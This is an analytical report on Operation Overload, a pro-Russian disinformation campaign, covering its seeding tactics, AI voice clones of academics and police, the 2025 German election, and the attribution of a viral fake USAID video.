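# Operation Overload in 2025: a pro-Russian influence campaign's use of AI voice clones and image generators

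## What Operation Overload is and how it worked before 2025

Operation Overload is a pro-Russian influence operation, a coordinated, deceptive effort to shift public opinion while hiding who is behind it. Since at least August 2023, its operators have produced short videos, screenshots and doctored photographs that pass for the work of real news outlets, public agencies and celebrities. Most of these fakes attack Ukraine or the governments that support it. Unusually, the operators also send the fakes to journalists and fact-checkers and ask whether the story is true. They have continued despite several public exposures, and Euronews (2026) reported on their videos around the Milan Olympics in February 2026.

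Anyone examining one of these videos has to answer four separate questions: is it fake, did this campaign make it, is the Russian state behind the campaign, and was AI used to make the video? For example, a crudely edited clip made without AI can still be the campaign's work. The term "Russia-aligned" means that a campaign serves Russian state interests, but leaves open whether the state directs or pays for it.

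### Three names for one campaign

The French news agency AFP and Antibot4Navalny, an anonymous volunteer group that tracks Russian bots, exposed part of the operation in January 2024. They found accounts on X replying to Western newsrooms with fabricated stories about Ukraine, and named the campaign Matryoshka, after the Russian nesting dolls. Meanwhile, the Finnish software company CheckFirst and the research organisation Reset Tech were following the same fakes on Telegram, and CheckFirst learned that newsrooms were also receiving them by email. In June 2024, *Operation Overload* (Atanasova, Lesplingart et al., 2024) described this wider operation and renamed it, because "Matryoshka" had referred only to the activity on X.

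The third name, Storm-1679, is Microsoft's and appears in its *Russian influence efforts converge on 2024 Paris Olympic Games* (2024), which came out the same week. *Operation Overload Impersonates Media to Influence 2024 US Election* (2024), by the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future, treats all three names as one operation. Microsoft and CheckFirst independently traced a fake CIA video to the same hacked X account, which supports treating them as one.

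### From Telegram to the inbox

That CIA video imitates an agency press release warning people to stay away from the Paris Olympics because of terrorism. According to Atanasova and colleagues, fakes like this spread first through Russian-language Telegram channels, then through Kremlin-aligned websites, then on X, and finally by email.

Researchers call the first placement seeding. VIGINUM's *Matriochka* (2024), a technical report by the French agency that tracks foreign digital interference, confirms that, with one exception, the fakes seem to have appeared first on Russian-language Telegram channels. In three cases that VIGINUM timed, the fake reached X between 41 hours and just under five days later.

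The best evidence of coordination on Telegram comes from a different fake, an image of an Italian billboard for a pizza named after President Zelensky. Atanasova and colleagues found the identical file on three channels within one second, about fifteen seconds after it was first uploaded. According to their analysis, Telegram's compression leaves a slightly different trace in an image for each account that uploads it, so identical copies on several channels suggest that one person can post on all of them. They acknowledge that the method is not fully accurate, and it does not identify that person. The fakes then spread from Telegram to Russian state media and to outlets such as the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian news sites.

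An account whose profile still showed a teenager from Puerto Rico posted the CIA video on X in February 2024. The account had posted in Spanish until March 2014, then stopped for nine years before it promoted another fake in November 2023. CheckFirst calls an account in this role a seeder. Other accounts, called "pingers", then reply to newsrooms with a link to the seeder's post and ask them to verify it. The accounts swap roles from one fake to the next. According to VIGINUM, two or three seeders post within minutes of each other, and the replies begin 30 to 45 minutes later. The replies continue for hours at an average of one every 45 seconds, with 50 to 150 targets for each fake.

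Analysts disagree about whether people or software did this work. VIGINUM thinks people did it, because the accounts made mistakes typical of humans. One account pasted in the text meant for another, and one apparently mistook a user called "lobs" for the magazine Le Nouvel Obs. Recorded Future describes automation, probably rented from outside suppliers. Both may be right, since Recorded Future was also looking at a bot network, a set of automated accounts that like or repost content to make it look popular.

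Emails to newsrooms came last. On 15 February 2024, someone sent a newsroom an email with the subject "C.I.A. News Olympics", saying that a video looked very much like the truth but might be fake. VIGINUM identified the video as Matryoshka's that same month, according to Deccan Herald's *Fake news reports and videos seek to undermine the Paris Olympics*. The senders used Gmail accounts and wrote only on working days, skipping Western bank holidays. They posed as worried citizens, and quite a few complained about "Kremlin propaganda" or offered to help fight fakes while linking to the channels that spread them.

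Recipients who followed the links often found the same false story told through several kinds of fake at once, to make it seem widely reported. CheckFirst and Reset Tech call this content amalgamation. In one post on X, the operators paired a doctored photograph of graffiti with a fabricated screenshot of the newspaper Le Parisien covering that graffiti. A fact-checker looking for a second source would find one that the operators had also made.

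### Why write to fact-checkers?

Operation Overload emails its fakes to the people best equipped to expose them, which seems self-defeating. In February 2024 a journalist at the German outlet CORRECTIV answered one of the emails with an assessment of the stories in it. The sender replied from the same Gmail address, professed respect for CORRECTIV's judgement, and asked whether its work could "be seen by as many people as possible". Atanasova and colleagues take this as proof that the operators want exposure for their stories, even in a debunk. They may well be right, but one polite email is weak evidence, because the sender was posing as a sincere reader, who might have asked the same thing.

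The paper also charts the spread of a single fake, post by post. It peaked as the fact-checks came out, then stopped except for a few reposts weeks later. This pattern is consistent with a campaign that wanted its fakes fact-checked. It could also mean that the fact-checks stopped the spread, though that makes the later reposts harder to explain.

Besides gaining exposure, the campaign could take up fact-checkers' time, since several outlets often checked the same fake. The New Arab identified two instances in which the campaign disrupted fact-checkers' work. VIGINUM noticed that outlets which responded or published an analysis were then targeted much more heavily. It concluded that the main aim was probably to discredit fact-checkers and the media, and that reaching an audience was secondary. The view counts support this. One graffiti fake had 720 views eight days after operators sent it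 to 162 X accounts. VIGINUM also suspects that the operators were recycling material first made for Russian audiences. If so, approaching each Western newsroom took very little extra work and would be worthwhile even if it achieved little.

### What the 2024 reports counted

For the June 2024 report, 20 organisations provided 221 emails. The researchers separately collected more than 250 fakes from August 2023 to April 2024, including over 150 videos and 53 graffiti images, and mapped 100 X accounts that spread them. Those accounts targeted more than 800 organisations in over 75 countries. *Operation Overload*, CheckFirst's announcement of the report, puts the number of posts involved at nearly 2,400.

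The researchers then searched for coverage of a sample of roughly 50 fakes and found 250 articles by fact-checkers and news media. They estimate that the full collection of 250 fakes would yield two or three times as many articles. Summaries of the report present the 250 fakes and 250 articles together, but the two do not correspond one to one. The count of 800 targeted organisations includes bystanders, because X automatically tags everyone named in a post when someone replies to it. VIGINUM, using its own data, counted just over 500 targeted accounts.

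Atanasova, Lesplingart and Kuster (2024) gave a much larger number in *Operation Overload Activity Update September 2024*, estimating that the operators had sent 71,000 emails since January. They multiplied the number of addresses on a contact list they had obtained, 245, by the number of emails that CheckFirst itself had received. The estimate assumes that every address received every email, which nobody has shown, so 71,000 is better treated as an upper guess than as a count.

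### AI before 2025

The campaign used voice cloning, which is AI-generated speech that imitates a real person's voice, from early on. In the summer of 2023, pro-Kremlin Telegram channels began promoting *Olympics Has Fallen*, a feature-length film attacking the leadership of the International Olympic Committee. It opened with a copy of Netflix's intro and was narrated by an AI imitation of Tom Cruise's voice. Microsoft found that the makers had also invented five-star newspaper reviews. They tricked American celebrities into appearing to endorse the film by buying personal video greetings from them on the website Cameo and re-editing the clips. Atanasova and colleagues reported that a year later the series was cloning the voices of other public figures, including Elon Musk.

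By October 2024 Recorded Future was also finding AI voiceovers on ordinary short fakes, mostly those imitating USA Today and those in Ukrainian. These voiceovers used a synthetic newsreader to make a clip sound professional, rather than attributing invented words to a real person as a voice clone does. Impersonations of real people later spread to academia. AFP, in a story carried by Courthouse News, described AI fakes of universities on Bluesky.

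Hannes Mareen, an image-forensics researcher at Ghent University, examined the 53 graffiti images for the June 2024 report and found signs of forgery in 42, though the signs were weak in ten of those. Mareen thought that a designer had drawn the graffiti by hand in software such as Adobe Illustrator and blended it onto photographs of real walls, because the lettering and perspective were too consistent for AI tools. That test was reasonable in 2024, when text-to-image generators, AI models that make a picture from a written description, still tended to garble words, but it would not be reliable now. The early campaign relied mainly on cutting and pasting existing material, such as old YouTube footage, stock music and a stolen logo. The 2024 reports include examples of AI use but no count of how often the campaign used it.

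### The turn to the US election

The campaign followed the news, moving from the Paris Olympics to the American presidential race in late August 2024. An F-16 that the United States had donated to Ukraine crashed on 26 August. A week later, newsrooms received a doctored photograph of graffiti showing the jet, along with fake Instagram posts about it under the names of Fox News, the New York Post and CNN. Atanasova and colleagues counted 22 election-related items by early September, including a claim that Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate, had a low IQ. Recorded Future counted at least four times as many attacks on Harris as on Donald Trump.

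Some of this material spread more widely than the graffiti had. Microsoft's *Russia leverages cyber proxies and Volga Flood assets in expansive influence efforts* (2024) describes a video about Harris, featuring a fake New York billboard, that drew more than 100,000 views on X within four hours of its release on Telegram. A raw view count does not separate bots from organic engagement (views, likes and shares by real users unconnected with the campaign). Recorded Future judged that the campaign's earlier efforts, against the French elections and the Olympics, had failed to attract much attention. The operators continued anyway. When CheckFirst announced its third report, *Operation Overload*, it put their output since September 2024 at over 700 emails and nearly 600 fakes.

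### What ties the campaign to Russia

The evidence that at least some of the operators work from Russia is fairly good. Besides the Telegram channels, it includes a slip on 29 February 2024, when the operators sent CORRECTIV one of their usual emails written partly in Russian. The same day, CORRECTIV and three other organisations got the same text in English from another address. CheckFirst later learned that someone had used a Russian residential internet connection to access one of the sending accounts in August 2024, just as the emails went out. It also found the contact card of an employee of Otri, a Russian marketing agency, attached to the account that hosted the campaign's QR codes. Guillaume Kuster, CheckFirst's chief executive, told The New Daily (2024) that the Otri link was "not proof of anything" but one more hint.

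Accounts that repeated these findings were more confident than the original. Atanasova and colleagues concluded in their September update that the operation was "likely originating from Russia". CheckFirst announced the same update in *Operation Overload* (2024), writing that the findings "confirm" a Russian base. Recorded Future, citing CheckFirst's evidence, wrote "almost certainly". "Likely" fits the evidence best, because a residential connection can relay traffic from elsewhere.

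There is less evidence that the Russian state directs the campaign. In June 2024 Atanasova and colleagues wrote that the actors were likely affiliated with or supported by "Russian state mechanisms or pro-Kremlin groups", which leaves open whether the state was involved. VIGINUM found that the campaign met the French criteria for foreign digital interference, which require the direct or indirect involvement of a foreign actor but not necessarily of a state. It had no technical evidence linking the accounts on X to whoever made the fakes, so the makers and the distributors may be different people. It also noted that one of the Telegram channels appears in leaked documents from a body that may have ties to Russia's Presidential Administration. Recorded Future inferred a "likely" ongoing relationship with the Russian government or affiliated organisations from the skill and money the work seemed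 to need, and from how well it suited the Kremlin.

Microsoft went furthest in linking the campaign to the Kremlin. In September 2024 it reported that three Russian influence actors, including Storm-1679, had turned on Harris at about the same time, and it attributed the shared timing to direction "from the top of the Kremlin". It said it had seen similar shifts against the Democratic candidate before the two previous presidential elections. But Joe Biden had left the race that summer, so anyone hostile to the Democrats needed a new target. Common interests and some mutual imitation could produce much the same pattern without an order. Microsoft cited US Justice Department disclosures that Russia's Presidential Administration backed Doppelganger, a separate Russian campaign known for cloning news websites, but it cited nothing comparable for Storm-1679.

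## Cloned voices of academics, police and reporters, January to March 2025

Late in 2024, Operation Overload began making videos that attributed invented political speeches to real but little-known people, most of them academics. That December, the Russian investigative news outlet The Insider published an early account of these videos, *Fake AI versions of world-renowned academics are spreading claims*, which it worked on with Antibot4Navalny.

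### How the operators build a video

The operators start with a genuine video in which an academic, a student or some other expert gives their name and employer and begins to talk about their subject. They keep that opening, then cut to stock footage or photographs while a synthetic copy of the speaker's voice delivers a political message. Because the speaker is off screen, the operators don't need to fake lip movements. They often add the logo of a news outlet or an institution. According to The Insider's *Russian disinfo network “Matryoshka” is migrating to Bluesky*, they post the result with a caption such as "Do you think that's true?" and tag newsrooms and fact-checkers, and hundreds of other accounts repost it.

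One of the best-documented examples is a video that opens with Ronald Hutton, a historian at the University of Bristol, talking about the study of folklore. The picture then changes to a portrait of President Zelensky, and a clone of Hutton's voice calls Zelensky a vampire who feeds on the lives of the citizens he sends to war. The Insider and Antibot4Navalny found the original recording, which is about folklore and vampires but never mentions Zelensky or Ukraine. The scriptwriter seems to have watched it and picked up the theme.

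Hutton told the outlet that the political statements were not his. His denial and the original recording show that the video is fake, but not how the operators made the voice, since a human mimic could have read the script. The evidence for AI comes from the University of Bristol, which examined the video at The Insider's request and confirmed that its makers had used AI. The Insider does not describe the university's method.

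Other videos used people from Cambridge, Harvard, Princeton and Sciences Po in Paris. Several of these videos moved from X to Bluesky, a smaller rival. The Insider counted four there in December and six in February 2025, in *Elon Musk shares fake video created by Russian disinfo network*. They were not widely shared. Of the first four, the most popular had 288 reposts and another had four.

*Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (Gohsen, Libera and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people detect cloned voices in news video. The researchers trained an open-source voice-cloning model on at least an hour of speech from each of four BBC and NBC newsreaders, then laid the cloned voices over news footage in which no speaker appears. Thirty volunteers caught 71 percent of the clones when they watched the footage and 63 percent when they only heard the sound,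 where guessing would catch half. But the volunteers had listened to samples of the real voices beforehand and were looking for fakes, which most people scrolling through X are not doing.

The same paper cites an earlier experiment with recordings that mix real and cloned speech, as the Hutton video does. Listeners correctly identified only 16 percent of them, compared with the roughly 33 percent expected from guessing at random among the three possible answers (real, fake or partly fake). A genuine opening seems to disguise the cloned speech that follows very effectively.

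### What ISD counted

The main study of the campaign in this period is *Stolen voices* (May 2025) by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which researches extremism and disinformation. The study covers 135 items that the campaign posted on X from January to March 2025. The posts targeted ten countries, above all Germany, France and Ukraine, in ten languages, including Arabic, Indonesian and Japanese. The operators used the logos of 81 organisations or the voices of people connected with them. More than three-quarters of these organisations were media outlets, universities or law enforcement agencies. The branding of Deutsche Welle, Germany's international broadcaster, appeared most often, in 15 videos.

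Roughly 40 percent of the videos combined what looked like real footage of academics, reporters or police officers with AI-generated audio. ISD does not say how many of the 135 items were videos, so the number of clones can't be calculated. Many videos were still just a clip with false claims and a stolen logo on top, and the operators were still forging newspaper headlines and graffiti. One graffiti image, supposedly from California, showed Zelensky tearing apart the word "USAID", the name of the American foreign aid agency.

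ISD found its sample by searching for the narratives and countries that Russian operations usually target, so it was less likely to find fakes on unexpected subjects. The ranking of target countries also partly reflects where the analysts looked. The study leaves out whatever the campaign posted only on Telegram or Bluesky, and X deleted some posts before anyone could record them, so the figure of 135 is best read as a minimum.

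### Why academics?

The operators cloned academics about four times as often as people from other sectors. ISD's explanation is that viewers regard academics as authorities but don't recognise them, which makes it hard to tell where the real speech ends and the cloned voice begins.

That is plausible, though knowing the voice may help less than one would expect. Gohsen and colleagues cite a study in which participants who heard a clone of a professor they knew recognised it as a clone only 37 percent of the time. It may matter more that few people know an obscure academic's politics. Very few could say whether a particular folklorist supports sanctions, whereas most people have some idea what the French president thinks about Ukraine and would be suspicious if he suddenly reversed himself.

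Academics also have a lot of recorded speech online that can be used to clone their voices. ElevenLabs, which sells voice cloning, suggests at least 30 minutes of source audio, and a few recorded talks provide that much. According to WIRED's *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools*, the campaign posted a video on X in February 2025 in which Isabelle Bourdon, a senior lecturer at the University of Montpellier, seemed to urge Germans to riot and to vote for the far-right party Alternative für Deutschland (AfD).

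### The German election

Ten days before Germany's election on 23 February, ISD's *Coordinated disinformation network uses AI, media impersonation to target German election* (2025) described a network of 48 X accounts that posted fakes about the country and more than 6,000 bots that reposted them. The accounts had started in November with stories about German antisemitism and turned to the election on 10 January. They posted 33 videos about it that month, 19 of them between 27 and 30 January. ISD gives 2.5 million views in total and an average of 52,488 per post, which implies about 48 posts, or one per account, so the operators may have been treating the accounts as disposable.

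Twenty-two of the January posts were about terrorism. The operators invented warnings of attacks on polling stations and attributed them to Germany's foreign intelligence service, the CIA, Britain's MI6 and Israel's Mossad. One post said voting was "not worth dying for" unless the vote went to the AfD. Ten videos accused politicians, mostly from the centre-right CDU and CSU, of crimes such as corruption and child abuse.

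The operators made one fake terror warning from a real video by West Midlands Police in England, in which a special constable (a volunteer officer) talks about the work. Halfway through, a voice that ISD considered likely to be AI-generated says that "a series of major terrorist attacks" is planned in Germany during the election, and that the police have told their German colleagues. The operators also altered a Thanksgiving greeting by the University of Virginia's president so that he seemed to back the AfD.

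In February ISD wrote only that the network shared traits with Operation Overload, such as stolen branding, AI audio, QR codes and the tagging of fact-checkers. Recorded Future's *Stimmen aus Moskau* (2025), published the same day, attributed the police video to the campaign outright. It also reported that some of the German fakes carried a QR code surrounded by Morse code that spelled out a homophobic slur in Russian against American intelligence officers. Researchers had found similar messages in the campaign's videos during the US election. The Morse code is better evidence than the stolen logos that the same people made the German fakes, because other pro-Russian campaigns also steal logos.

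The two organisations disagree about the intended audience. Recorded Future thought the videos were very likely meant to sway German opinion and turnout. ISD noted that none of the network's posts were in German, and concluded that the operators wanted to discredit the election abroad. But ISD also noted that some of the politicians attacked, such as Michael Piazolo and Andreas Scheuer, are hardly known outside the German-speaking world, which makes them odd targets for a foreign audience. The operators may not have given the audience much thought. Recorded Future considered the campaign very unlikely to change the election result.

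### How researchers judged AI use

For the February study, ISD's analysts examined the videos and ran specialised software, which they do not name. One clue was that the sound became more robotic partway through, usually after stock footage had replaced the speaker on screen. This change is decent evidence of an edit but weaker evidence of AI, because a human voiceover recorded in another room would also sound different. *Stolen voices* gives its 40 percent figure without an error rate, and most of the clones have no published check as thorough as the one on the Hutton video.

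AI Incident Database's *Incident 1060*, an entry in a public catalogue of harms involving AI, describes the impersonations more cautiously, as "purported" AI-generated content. It names no voice-cloning product. Its list of implicated AI systems contains only generic "deepfake" and "synthetic audio generation" technology, plus X, Telegram, Bluesky and social media platforms in general, where the videos appeared. The entry draws on ISD's study and two newspaper articles and mentions no test of its own, so it should not count as independent evidence on whether AI was used. Its incident date, 6 May 2025, is the day ISD published. A separate entry, number 909, covers the December videos of academics and also lists the AI's developer as "unknown".

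### Reach and harm

Only one of ISD's 135 items, a fake news report about USAID, drew much response from real users. It passed 4.2 million views. Bots supplied most of the likes and shares on the others. One post, about explosives near German polling stations, received all 202 of its reposts at 6:33 pm on 27 January, six minutes after it went up. The same bots promote cryptocurrency and pro-China posts, which suggests they belong to a commercial service with several customers.

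Later assessments were also negative. *Cheap Tricks*, a report by Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) for the social media analysis company Graphika, describes the campaign's AI voiceovers as low quality and says the campaign largely fails to reach people outside its own network. ISD titled its follow-up on the next quarter *Operation Overload's underwhelming influence and evolving tactics* (2025).

About 80 percent of the posts that ISD identified were still on X when ISD published its findings. This probably overstates how much of the campaign's output survived, since posts that X removed quickly never entered the sample. Even so, fakes of most of the people and institutions in the sample were still publicly visible, in some cases months later.

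A fake video can harm the person it imitates even if few people watch it. ISD warns that academics could face threats or trouble at work after their cloned voices praise terrorists or criticise vaccines, and that police forces may find it harder to get real warnings across. The study reports no case of either harm. First-hand accounts mostly describe shock. BBC's *British 999 call handler's voice cloned by Russian network using AI* concerns an emergency medical adviser from Preston whose cloned voice was used in a video campaign that spread fear before Poland's presidential election in May 2025. The voice came from a North West Ambulance Service video, according to The Independent's *AI-cloned voice of 999 call handler used in Russian disinformation operation*, and the call handler found the copy convincing. Both outlets blame a Russian campaign that used the same method, but neither names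 Operation Overload.

A public denial also draws attention to the fake, so it isn't obvious how someone who has been impersonated should respond. ISD recommends telling people that the campaign has impersonated them and letting them decide what to do. Recorded Future advises the public not to engage with the posts, on the theory that the operators use engagement figures to justify their government contracts.

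### Stolen identities on Bluesky

During the same weeks, the campaign also impersonated people by using their names, which doesn't require AI. Fecher, Warren and colleagues studied its Bluesky accounts from January and February 2025 in *Operation Overload - Matryoshka's Next Layer* (2026). The report came out of a student investigation course at Clemson University in South Carolina, described on Media Forensics Hub's *Creative Inquiry* page. The team found accounts in the names of moderately known people, from political candidates to university staff. Many people with a profile on X had not yet joined Bluesky, so users had no genuine account to compare with the fake one. The fake accounts promoted right-wing German politics in the run-up to the election.

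By April 2026 the operators were breaking into real accounts instead. The Star's *Bluesky says Kremlin is hacking its platform to spread propaganda* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times story, reports that they hijacked hundreds. Pamela Wood, a political reporter at The Baltimore Banner, was on holiday when Bluesky suspended her account for posting a fake New York Post story. A Hollywood filmmaker's account posted an AI-doctored video of a Canadian police official criticising President Macron of France. Bluesky said the intruders had probably used login details from earlier data breaches, according to Arab News' *Bluesky accounts hijacked in pro-Russia propaganda campaign*. That October, a new wave of posts targeted Macron again, along with Friedrich Merz, by then Germany's chancellor, according to The Insider's *Kremlin-linked Matryoshka bots accuse France's Macron of militarism* (2026).

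Clemson's researchers linked the hijackings to the Social Design Agency, the Moscow company that Recorded Future identifies as the operator of Doppelganger. This attribution is much more specific than those made in 2024. The New York Times story does not give the evidence for this link, and it concerns accounts hijacked in 2026, so it can't by itself establish who made the cloned voices a year earlier.

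## The fake E! News video about USAID, and who made it

Only one of the 135 items in ISD's sample was a real success, a 36-second video about USAID that spread widely on X in early February 2025. President Trump had frozen American foreign aid on 20 January, and Elon Musk, who led the new Department of Government Efficiency, was dismantling USAID. The video showed the logo of E! News, an American entertainment outlet, over pictures of film stars with President Zelensky.

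Travis (2025), in *E! News Did NOT Report Ben Stiller, Angelina Jolie, Sean Penn*, transcribed the narration for the fact-checking site Lead Stories. A woman with a British accent says that USAID sponsored American celebrities' visits to Ukraine, and lists what each supposedly received: $20 million for Angelina Jolie, $8 million for Orlando Bloom, $5 million for Sean Penn, $4 million for Ben Stiller and $1.5 million for Jean-Claude Van Damme. The narrator says the aim was to make Zelensky more popular abroad, especially in the United States. Van Damme is Belgian, and the video's makers misspelled his name, as Truthmeter's *Fake video claims USAID paid Hollywood actors to visit Ukraine* pointed out.

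### How fact-checkers disproved it

E! News told AFP on 5 February that the video was not authentic and had not come from the outlet. When Travis searched its website for "USAID", the only results were stories about the sprinter Usain Bolt. The video is therefore fake, but that doesn't quite prove that nobody paid the actors.

Stiller wrote on X that he had paid for his trip himself. The UN refugee agency, for which he is a goodwill ambassador, confirmed the next day that he funds his own travel. Penn's lawyer, Mathew Rosengart, said Penn had also paid for his own trip, according to Ahmed's PolitiFact fact-check, *No, USAID didn’t pay Hollywood actors millions of dollars to visit Ukraine* (2025). Rosengart threatened legal action in a statement to AFP. Bloom denied the claim on Instagram on 7 February, according to Gwara Media's *No, E!News didn’t release video about Hollywood stars receiving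 USAID money* (2025). Jolie had made no statement by the end of February, though a UN spokesperson had said in 2022 that she went to Ukraine in a personal capacity. Van Damme's representatives did not immediately answer Ahmed's questions.

Atkinson (2025), in *False claims USAID paid celebs to visit Ukraine linked to Russian disinformation*, searched the US government's official spending database for the Australian news agency AAP and found no evidence that USAID had funded any of the five actors' trips. Such a search could miss money that passed through several subcontractors, but the claimed sums are implausible in any case. Ahmed reports that USAID grantees without their own travel policy had to follow the State Department's limits, which for Kyiv were $319 a day for lodging, meals and other expenses. At that rate, Jolie's alleged $20 million would cover about 170 years of expenses in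 Kyiv.

### The path to Elon Musk

The video was one of several fakes about USAID that circulated under the names of Voice of America, France 24 and E! News. The Insider's *Fake video about USAID shutdown shared by Elon Musk* cites Bot Blocker, the project behind the Antibot4Navalny account, as saying that the fakes began appearing on X and Bluesky on 3 February. Some of them insulted Trump and Musk for closing USAID, then implied that the agency had supported independent media abroad only to serve American interests. The Insider does not say whether the clip about the actors was already circulating that day.

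Accounts of what happened next differ. According to The New York Times' *Falsehoods Fuel the Right-Wing Crusade Against U.S.A.I.D* (2025), the clip first surfaced on X, in a post by an account that researchers say spreads Russian disinformation. Articles on two Russian sites, Tsargrad and Pravda, came afterwards. Atkinson puts those sites and Russian Telegram channels ahead of the spread on social media. DW's *Trump's team targets USAID with false claims* (2025) suggests that the claim may have started with the Pravda article, which itself gave Tsargrad as its source. (This is the Pravda network of websites, which Ahmed mistakes for a state-sponsored newspaper.)

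All three versions could be roughly right. A little-noticed post on X may have come first, then the Russian sites and channels, and then the large American accounts that made the video famous. Atkinson also writes about when the claim appeared, while The New York Times tracks the video. None of them publishes the times of the earliest posts, which would settle the order. The order matters for attribution because VIGINUM found in 2024 that the campaign's fakes almost always appeared on Telegram before X.

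Telegram did little for the video's reach. Gwara Media found the story on pro-Russian channels with more than 100,000 subscribers, where it drew several hundred views. The video reached a wide audience on 5 February, when an anonymous X account called "I Meme Therefore I Am" posted it and told Americans that their taxes had paid for the trips. Oremus and Jiménez, writing in The Washington Post, describe the account as right-leaning, with more than 700,000 followers. Musk, who had 220 million followers, reposted the video.

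Meduza's *Elon Musk and Trump Jr. repost fake E! News video about USAID* reports that Donald Trump Jr., the president's son, shared the video after Musk did and commented that USAID might turn out to be the biggest fraud ever committed against Americans. By 6 February, people were also sharing it on TikTok and on Truth Social, the president's platform.

X users attached a correction through Community Notes, the platform's crowdsourced fact-checking system. The Insider reported in an earlier story that Musk left the video on his page until well after that. It was still elsewhere on X in May. Ukrinform's *Russian fake* describes later Russian-language posts that falsely claimed the White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, had confirmed the payments.

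### Four million views or thirteen million?

Meduza reported that the post with the video had 3.8 million views. Three months later, ISD reported more than 4.2 million, which it describes in one place as views of a post and in another as views of the video. The figures are close, so both probably refer to the anonymous account's post, which would have gained some views between the two reports.

The Insider, citing Bot Blocker, reports that the video had more than 13 million views and a thread summarising it had another 12 million, and adds these up to a reach of over 25 million. It does not explain how the 13 million was counted. Bot Blocker probably added together the views of many posts containing the same clip, which would make its figure compatible with ISD's. The total of 25 million is less useful because many people must have seen both the video and the thread, and some who read the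 thread never saw the video.

One post had about four million views on X, and all the copies there together may have had three times as many. X counts a view whenever a post appears on a user's screen, so the lower figure does not mean that four million people watched the clip. Neither figure appears to include views on TikTok, Facebook, Instagram or Truth Social.

### Testing the attribution

Dozens of articles blamed Russia for the video, but they relied on a handful of people. The most quoted was Darren Linvill, co-director of Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub, who wrote on X that the clip had every sign of being a Russian fabrication "planted and spread using familiar methods". Ahmed, The New York Times and the AFP fact-check that Truthmeter relays all cite Linvill, and 10News refers to a Clemson researcher who had spoken to USA Today, so together they count as only one source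 for the attribution.

Linvill's evidence is better than most because he traced the clip. According to The New York Times, he followed it from its first appearance on X through a network of accounts that had distributed Russian fakes before. Clemson's hub later named Operation Overload as the apparent maker. The Times also reports that a private company with Kremlin links leads the campaign's work, but the newspaper doesn't name the company or give evidence. The tracing is good evidence that pro-Russian accounts launched the video, but weaker evidence of who made it, because an account that regularly shares Russian fakes may take them from several operations.

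On 5 February, Olga Robinson, assistant editor of the BBC's fact-checking unit, BBC Verify, separately called the video "extremely similar in style" to a Russian operation that the BBC had investigated. Check Your Fact's *No, E! News Did Not Report USAID Paid Celebrities Millions To Visit* (2025) quotes her post. The BBC's *False video claims Hollywood stars were paid by USAID to visit Ukraine* also refers to the operation's "hallmarks". Robinson describes an operation that impersonates media outlets and attacks Ukraine, which fits Operation Overload, though she does not name it. She knew the material well, but resemblance alone can't exclude an imitator. Atkinson's link to a Russian campaign also rests on similarity.

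Bot Blocker may have had the best evidence, because it follows the campaign's accounts and could have seen whether they posted the clip. It also found that other fakes about USAID had appeared two days earlier and that E! News was one of the names they borrowed, which is more specific evidence than a general resemblance. The group told the Russian outlet Agentstvo that the clip was part of a bot campaign against USAID, which included videos about supposed USAID "biolabs" in Ukraine. However, neither Meduza nor The Insider identifies the accounts involved, so readers have to take the group's word for it. The Insider's first story called the video only "likely linked" to Matryoshka, and its later story, based on Bot Blocker's work, dropped the "likely" without showing what had changed.

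ISD counted the video among the campaign's output in May. Its judgement carries some weight because its analysts had examined the rest of the sample and could compare them, but ISD never explained in the study what tied this video to the campaign. The press had been reporting the attribution for three months by then, and ISD may partly have relied on it. Bot activity, which marks the campaign's other posts, was of little help in identifying this one because real users made the video popular.

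Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation adds the least evidence about who made the video. UNITED24 Media's *Elon Musk Shares Fake Video Claiming USAID Paid Hollywood Stars* reported that the Center's head, Andrii Kovalenko, wrote that Russians had created it. UNN's *Musk reposts fake video about USAID and Western stars in Ukraine* gives the Center's reasoning, which is that E! News never published the story. That shows that somebody forged the video, but not who. The Center doesn't name a particular operation, and it is a government body of a country at war with Russia.

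That leaves Clemson, BBC Verify and Bot Blocker as the main independent sources, with ISD as a partly independent fourth. They used different methods and broadly agree. The video very likely came from a pro-Russian operation, probably Operation Overload, but nobody has published evidence that connects the file to the people who run the campaign.

### Influencers, bots and Storm-1516

Linvill told Oremus and Jiménez that the video was first seeded with pro-Russian influencers who have real followers. This fits Operation Overload poorly, because the campaign normally relies on bots and on disposable or hijacked accounts.

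Working through influencers is more typical of Storm-1516, a separate Russian operation that has also been active since at least August 2023. According to a VIGINUM report published by SGDSN, the French defence and security secretariat, the operators release a story through throwaway accounts or people they pay, sometimes place it in foreign news outlets to make it look respectable, and rely on pro-Russian figures to amplify it. The operators' favourite theme is also close to that of the USAID video. VIGINUM counted fourteen Storm-1516 operations that accused Zelensky and people around him of spending Western aid on luxuries such as yachts, villas and a casino in Cyprus.

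One fact-checker, Singapore's Black Dot Research, did attribute the video to Storm-1516. Its *Did USAID pay celebrities millions of dollars to visit Ukraine?* (2025) calls Storm-1516 the network "where the fake video appeared" and gives no evidence for this. It cites the experts quoted by AFP and PolitiFact for the video's Russian origin, but the expert in both fact-checks is Linvill, whose own research centre attributes the video to Operation Overload. Black Dot may have confused the two operations because Microsoft's name for Operation Overload, Storm-1679, is similar.

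The video's form also suggests that Operation Overload, rather than Storm-1516, made it. According to the VIGINUM report, Storm-1516 generally uses deepfakes and videos of uneven quality, some with amateur actors playing witnesses or whistleblowers. The E! News clip combines a stolen logo, existing pictures and a list of numbers, with no witness or story to investigate. Operation Overload had been making fakes this way since 2023.

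Pro-Russian influencers look for material like this and could have found the clip on their own, or its makers could have passed it to them. Either would explain the unusual distribution more simply than a different maker would. Linvill's word "seeded" implies that the makers passed it on, but the published interview does not include the evidence for this. VIGINUM also found that other Russian operations help spread Storm-1516's stories, so how a fake spreads is weak evidence of who made it.

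### Did the makers use AI?

The AI Incident Database covers the video in entry 1061, *Reportedly Viral USAID Disinformation Video Linked to Russian-Aligned Campaign Known as Matryoshka*. Its editors write that researchers suspect the campaign of using AI-generated narration and editing, but that nobody has independently confirmed this. The two articles the entry draws on support that conclusion. The New York Times mentions only a narrator with a British accent. The Washington Post says the campaign typically uses AI voiceovers, which is a reason to suspect AI here but doesn't confirm it.

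Testing whether the voice is AI-generated would also be harder here than for the cloned academics. The narrator does not impersonate a particular person, so there is no genuine recording to compare her with and nobody who can deny having spoken the words. A hired voice actor or any of several commercial speech generators could have produced the 36-second narration. The video would have been false either way, and probably just as popular.

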